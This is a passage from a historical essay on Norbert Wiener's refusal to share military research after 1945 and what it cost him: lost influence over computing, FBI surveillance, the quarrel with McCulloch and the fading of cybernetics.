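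In *Retrospective*, an obituary for the journal *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. But the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues he was pushed out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to visit their old chief, a Communist, in Paris. This gave James Chadwick, the head of the British team, reason to remove its foreigners, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in Poland. Brown adds that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme.

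Rotblat may have wanted to leave at the same time as Chadwick wanted him to. He left eight months after the dinner, which suggests that Groves's remark was not his deciding reason. In an interview for the National Security Archive, Rotblat said he had doubted from the beginning whether his presence was justified, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

Of all these men, Rotblat came closest to Wiener's reasoning. The bomb convinced him that even pure research soon finds applications. He "wanted to decide" for himself how people would apply his own, and he moved into medical physics. When he left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. He did not publish the full story for four decades, so his example could not have influenced other scientists in the 1940s as Wiener's could.

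### Von Neumann, the friend on the other side

Von Neumann worked on weapons during the war and afterwards. He accepted government money for his research, advised the Air Force and eventually became a commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb project. Heims contrasted him with Wiener in a joint biography of the two men. In a *Physics Today* review of the book, *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides*, Andersen sets Wiener's "individualist refusal" against von Neumann's "cavalier incitement" of the arms race. According to Andersen, Heims even connects von Neumann's love of mathematical certainty with his attraction to power, which is a large inference. Andersen admired the book but thought the two men were similar in many ways.

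Dyson objected to Heims's division of Wiener and von Neumann into good and evil, and preferred Conway and Siegelman's treatment. He says they often cite Heims but do not always accept his judgments, and that they describe a friendship built on common interests and deep respect. His best evidence is a long letter from November 1946, which he found in Masani's biography. In it, von Neumann tells Wiener of "an intense need" to discuss the brain with him.

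Heims replied in The New York Review of Books that his book was full of material about the friendship. He had found that letter in the archives and quoted from it, and had described the two men's plans in early 1945 for a centre combining engineering and neurology. He added that both had opposed the anti-communist witch hunts of the McCarthy years, and that only their attitudes to the nuclear arms race could plausibly be called a struggle between black and white. This answers Dyson's charge that he had overlooked the friendship. Heims and the biography also disagree little on the main facts, because two men can like and respect each other while disagreeing completely about weapons.

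Wiener did not shun his friend von Neumann's work after Hiroshima, either. When von Neumann began building a computer at Princeton in 1946, Wiener recommended Julian Bigelow, his partner on the gun predictor, to take charge of the hardware, and Bigelow became the chief engineer. The Army and Navy helped pay for the machine, so the recommendation is hard to reconcile with Dyson's statement that Wiener decided in 1945 to have nothing more to do with government. His position seems to have hardened during the following year. After that he and von Neumann saw little of each other, though Dyson says the respect lasted.

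### What was unusual about Wiener's refusal

Other scientists had withheld information for political reasons before Wiener. In 1939, Szilard urged secrecy about fission, and Bridgman announced in *Science* that he would no longer discuss his experiments with citizens of totalitarian states. Both were trying to keep knowledge from foreign dictatorships, whereas Wiener withheld his from an American company in peacetime and told the public why.

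Wiener was also acting alone, over a report he had written himself. Acting alone suited his subject better than it would have suited nuclear physics. Szilard's inspectors could look for uranium ore and large factories, but a theory of prediction needs neither. Anyone with a copy of the report and enough mathematics could use it, and no treaty on atomic energy would have covered it. Only Wiener and the officials who held the remaining copies were in a position to refuse the engineer.

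## Wiener's later stand and what it cost him

Wiener kept up his refusal for the rest of his life, but he soon changed his mind about what withholding work could achieve. In August 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed his essay on military patronage. In its title, as Triclot cites it, he called the armed services "not fit almoners" (distributors of charity) for education and science. The essay widened the dispute from who may read a report to who pays for research.

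His next essay in the *Bulletin*, "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", appeared in November 1948. Strand quotes his complaint that the independent scientist was turning into "a morally irresponsible stooge in a science factory" even faster than he had expected. He still refused to give his results to anyone, whether an army officer or "the kept scientist of a great corporation", if he thought they would not serve science and humanity. This is a better rule than his 1947 pledge about future publications. Fenwick had objected that nobody could tell which results would prove useful to the military. Under the new rule Wiener had to judge only a particular person's purpose, though it left him the sole judge of what serves humanity.

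In July 1950, a few months after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, the *Atlantic* published Wiener's article "H-Bomb: Too Damn Close". By then, some other American scientists had informally vowed to take no part in research whose basic purpose was destruction, and the Atomic Energy Commission was struggling to find people to work on the new bomb, according to Suffolk University's *Prof. Kirtley F. mather, February 19, 1950* (1950). But the Korean War began that June, and by Triclot's account Wiener's run of articles against the arms race ended with it.

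He kept attacking the way the war had reorganised research, most memorably in a 1958 article for the *New Republic* called "Science: The Megabuck Era". At Wabash College in Indiana he left politics aside and argued that large, secret projects produced bad science, as Time reported. He said administrators had cut wartime problems into small pieces and given them to young scientists who never saw the whole. Secrecy then protected wasteful projects from inspection, and people valued a scientist by the money he spent. Wiener also worried that narrowly trained specialists would have nothing left "for their duties as citizens". He had argued in the 1947 letter that secrecy made scientists irresponsible. His argument at Wabash that it also made them worse at their jobs was more likely to persuade colleagues who did not share his politics.

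### From withholding to informing

Wiener explained his change of method in *Cybernetics*, in a passage since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). He wrote that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, taking readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and sending its output to motors. He argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and that the second would devalue the brain, at least for routine decisions. The average person would then have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

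He then explained, as he would again in his autobiography, that he could not suppress the new techniques because, if the scientists who worried about them held back, the work would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best he and his colleagues could do was help a large public understand what was happening and keep their own research to fields such as physiology and psychology, "most remote from war and exploitation". Some of them hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh what they were adding to the concentration of power, but Wiener, writing in 1947, called this "a very slight hope".

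In the same year the *Atlantic* printed his refusal, Wiener accepted much of the case against his own pledge. He had already conceded in the letter that he could not keep one report from a determined engineer, and he now argued that withholding a whole field could make matters worse.

He took his warning to the labour unions first. One or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, listened sympathetically but agreed with him that union officials knew about wages and shop disputes and were unprepared for anything larger. He later corresponded for several years with Walter Reuther, who led the automobile workers. According to Triclot, the two men considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but nothing came of it. His popular 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, reached many more people. In it he predicted unemployment that would make the depression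 of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke", a line that Conway and Siegelman quote in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*.

Publicity also had a drawback, because Wiener could not choose his readers. He had turned away a scientist from an American aircraft company, but the Soviet military's computing specialists could read his work without asking him. Peters (2008) describes in *Betrothal and Betrayal* how Anatolii Kitov, a graduate of a Soviet military academy, read a copy of *Cybernetics* in 1952 and decided that it was serious science. Three years later Kitov and two mathematicians published one of the first two Soviet academic articles in its favour. One of the mathematicians taught at an artillery academy, and the other was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy. Kitov became deputy head of a defence ministry computing centre.

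### The wartime report goes on sale

In 1949 MIT's Technology Press and Wiley published the wartime report as a book, according to the references in Conway and Siegelman's 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Missile builders could then buy the text that Wiener had refused to send one of them. Cao (2025), in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate*, discusses both the letter and the report's later publication but dates the reprints to the 1950s and 1960s, which makes the gap between refusal and publication look much longer than it was.

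Wiener didn't technically break his pledge, because it covered only future work. The engineer could already apply to the government for the report, as Wiener had told him, so the book mainly helped people without military connections, such as economists and telephone engineers.

But in 1947 Wiener had been glad that the report was hard to find, and he had argued that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. By that reasoning he should not have let the book appear. Allowing it fits much better with his argument in *Cybernetics* that suppressing new techniques only leaves them to worse people. By 1949 he had largely given up trying to control his finished work, though he could still control what he worked on next.

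### Leaving the computer to others

Wiener chose to leave computing, and this loss followed more directly from his refusal than any other. He had seen early that future computers should be digital, that is, work with zeros and ones. In The New York Review of Books, Dyson mentions a 1940 memorandum in which Wiener explained the reasons in detail. After the war, most of the money for building computers came from the armed services or agencies close to them. Triclot writes that Wiener therefore left the field and turned to designing artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people.

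Some mathematicians found this puzzling. In November 1949 Wiener gave the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture on the use of feedback in artificial limbs. Davis, who sat in the front row, cannot recall him writing a single equation, and a heckler in the gallery called out, "Wiener, where's the mathematics?" Wiener's research led to a prototype, the Boston Arm, to which Conway and Siegelman trace later artificial limbs for wounded soldiers and Paralympic athletes.

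Wiener still had his professor's salary, and the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, gave him and Rosenblueth a five-year grant for their joint research in Mexico and at MIT. Most scientists would have lost more by refusing military work. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* describes laboratories that had come to depend on defence funds, with military agencies subsidising most scientific jobs directly or indirectly.

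Wiener lost influence over how people designed and used computers during the years when he was warning about both. He had argued that careful scientists who suppress a technique leave it to careless ones, and the same argument applies to careful scientists who leave the field. Wiener could answer that staying would have required him to accept military secrecy, which would have prevented him from warning anyone. That defence is reasonable, but it means he gave up one kind of influence to keep another. He also had less to give up than von Neumann would have, since he did not want to run a large project.

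### The FBI and the CIA

The biography's most serious claim about the consequences of Wiener's stand is that the government acted against him. According to a 2004 Book News synopsis, Conway and Siegelman present newly declassified documents showing how the CIA and FBI "sought to quash" his social activism. Davis, who is more restrained, describes the FBI's hostility to Wiener in the McCarthy era, which he dates from 1947 to 1954, and counts him among the scientists the authorities harassed severely. After the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy at the end of 1954, things became much quieter and Wiener was "in the clear".

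Those dates would fit a campaign that began with the letter, but Davis gives them for the whole era and does not say what prompted the FBI's interest. He finds that interest almost inevitable because Wiener met and wrote to a vast number of people around the world without regard to their politics. *The New York Times*, in a shortened extract on the Cybernetics Society page, attributes the unwelcome attention to Wiener's interest in cybernetics in the Soviet Union. That explanation fits the late 1950s better than Davis's period. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, scorned Wiener, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. Peters quotes the same newspaper that year calling him one of the West's "charlatans and obscurantists". Soviet academic journals did not treat cybernetics favourably until 1955, by which time, according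 to Davis, the trouble was dying down.

The CIA had an obvious reason to be interested in cybernetics. By the early 1960s Soviet planners hoped to run their economy through a national computer network. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, the plan was so ambitious that the CIA set up a panel to investigate it. In 1962 an aide to President Kennedy worried in a memo that computer-managed industry might give the Soviet Union a radically new production technology by 1970. An agency with that worry might well collect material on Wiener without trying to stop his activism.

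The files are hard to check. In 2018 the journalist JPat Brown asked the FBI for any Wiener files it had already processed for release (*Dr. Norbert Wiener (FBI)*), and the request produced no documents. This does not show that there was never a file, because Brown had not asked for a search of unprocessed records.

Davis writes that the book describes in some detail Wiener's years of anxiety under FBI surveillance. This harm was certainly imposed on him, since nobody chooses to have a government dossier. But Davis does not name a post, grant or publication that Wiener lost because of the surveillance. Wiener remained a professor at MIT, published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in the middle of the period, and taught in Paris in 1951 on a Fulbright. That was an American government award, so he did not refuse every connection with the government. The evidence that the FBI watched and frightened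 Wiener is much stronger than the evidence that it quashed his activism.

### Colleagues

Davis recalls that when he was a student, everyone knew about Wiener's refusal of military work. He says most mathematicians thought well of Wiener for it but went on choosing their own research as they pleased. The *Times* extract describes Wiener as at odds with many scientists over secrecy and commercialism. Both accounts can be true, since colleagues could like him and still disagree with him.

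Mathematicians still honoured Wiener after his refusal. They invited him to give the Gibbs Lecture, and in 1950 the International Congress of Mathematicians made him a plenary speaker. Some of his solitude also long predated the letter. Dyson writes that during Wiener's long middle years at MIT, colleagues who valued their time learned to hide when they saw him coming, because he would talk at great length about whatever was on his mind. His refusal isolated him in that few people followed it, which must have been discouraging but is different from being punished for it.

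### The break with McCulloch

The worst damage to Wiener's scientific circle came from a private quarrel. Warren McCulloch had moved to MIT to work with Wiener. Together with a group of younger men, including Walter Pitts and Jerome Lettvin, they planned to connect the theory of feedback with how neurons and brains work. In 1951 Wiener wrote an angry letter to MIT's president ending all connection with McCulloch and the younger men. Conway and Siegelman argue that Wiener's wife, Margaret, caused the break by falsely accusing the young men of seducing the Wieners' daughter Barbara.

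Dyson finds the case against Margaret convincing on the whole, but notes that the story of the accusation comes only from Rosenblueth, who told it to Lettvin and others about ten years later. Dyson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that Rosenblueth had a reason to invent it. The neuroscientist Patrick Wall guessed instead that McCulloch had given Wiener a mixture of established facts about the brain and things McCulloch merely thought should be true. In Wall's account, physiologists then attacked the theory Wiener built on this mixture, and Wiener believed McCulloch had set him up. Neither explanation involves missiles or the military, so the break does not count as a consequence of the refusal.

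The break's effects are much better documented than its cause. McCulloch fell into a long depression and Pitts never recovered. Brown, who reviewed the book for physicists in 2006, reports the biography's argument that the break doomed cybernetics as a unified field because McCulloch's team stopped developing Wiener's ideas. Dyson's claim that it also ended Wiener's work in biology goes too far, since Wiener added a chapter on brain waves to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* and in 1964 was honorary head of neurocybernetics at the Dutch institute for brain research. But the break did end his collaboration with the people best able to tell him whether a theory of the brain was any good.

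### Why cybernetics faded

Dyson has a technical explanation for the decline. Wiener meant cybernetics to include both analog and digital methods, but in practice his theory became analog because of his background. Analog methods describe the world in continuously varying quantities such as voltages. Wiener had been trained in the mathematics of such quantities, his gun predictor had worked with them, and neurophysiologists had persuaded him that the brain's feedback signals and chemical messengers did too. In 1948, the year *Cybernetics* appeared, Claude Shannon published a digital theory of communication that used many of Wiener's ideas and was far easier to apply. As digital computers spread over the next ten years, engineers learned Shannon's theory in their basic training and forgot cybernetics.

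The dates support this explanation, because Shannon's papers appeared three years before the quarrel with McCulloch. Engineers would probably have preferred them even if Wiener and McCulloch had stayed friends. The explanation accounts less well for the biologists and social scientists, who had not taken up cybernetics to design telephone lines. Triclot argues that cybernetics covered too many fields, and that their different research programmes divided it.

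Triclot also gives the best argument for connecting the decline with Wiener's politics. He believes that Wiener allied cybernetics with physiology and the social sciences partly to escape the militarisation of American research. On this view, the separation between cybernetics and artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s can't be understood without the political background, though Triclot calls this only part of the story. A field whose founder avoided military money could plausibly fall behind one that accepted it, but establishing this would require comparing how the two were funded, which Triclot's short paper does not do. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, suggests a more ordinary motive for the separation. The computer scientist John McCarthy apparently coined the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish his own young research programme from that of Wiener, an older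 and established professor.

Wiener lost less if one counts his ideas rather than the name cybernetics. Gurevich thinks that Wiener's approach, which used statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, now dominates the field under McCarthy's name for it, artificial intelligence. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) makes the similar point that people now tend to think of cybernetics as feedback control, although it influenced nearly all the pioneers of machine intelligence. Cao compares a chatbot's choice of the next word with the prediction of time series in the wartime report. The two are similar, but that does not prove that one descends directly from the other. When a reviewer of the biography treated cybernetics as a thing of the past, a reader wrote to the newspaper that it was "alive and well".

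### Fame and honours

Wiener became far better known after the refusal. *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* became best-sellers, and he spent much of his last decade travelling and lecturing. He visited India several times, where Nehru received him and the government took his advice on industry. He urged the government to found technical institutes, and Dyson gives him some credit for the country's later success in information technology.

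The Soviet Union denounced Wiener in 1950 but welcomed him with official adulation about a decade later, as much because of changes in Soviet science as because of Wiener himself. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, published in Baltic Worlds, explains that after Stalin's death, Soviet scientists and engineers used cybernetics to promote reform and attack Stalinist dogma. Wiener told his hosts that science must be free of political ideology, but they ignored this and continued to support cybernetics.

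His own government also honoured him. The biographical note in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* records the National Medal of Science, which President Johnson presented at the White House in January 1964. Officials were plainly not keeping him in disgrace by then, though the medal does not show how they had treated him before 1954. That March he travelled to Stockholm to lecture on cybernetics, and died there the day after he arrived.
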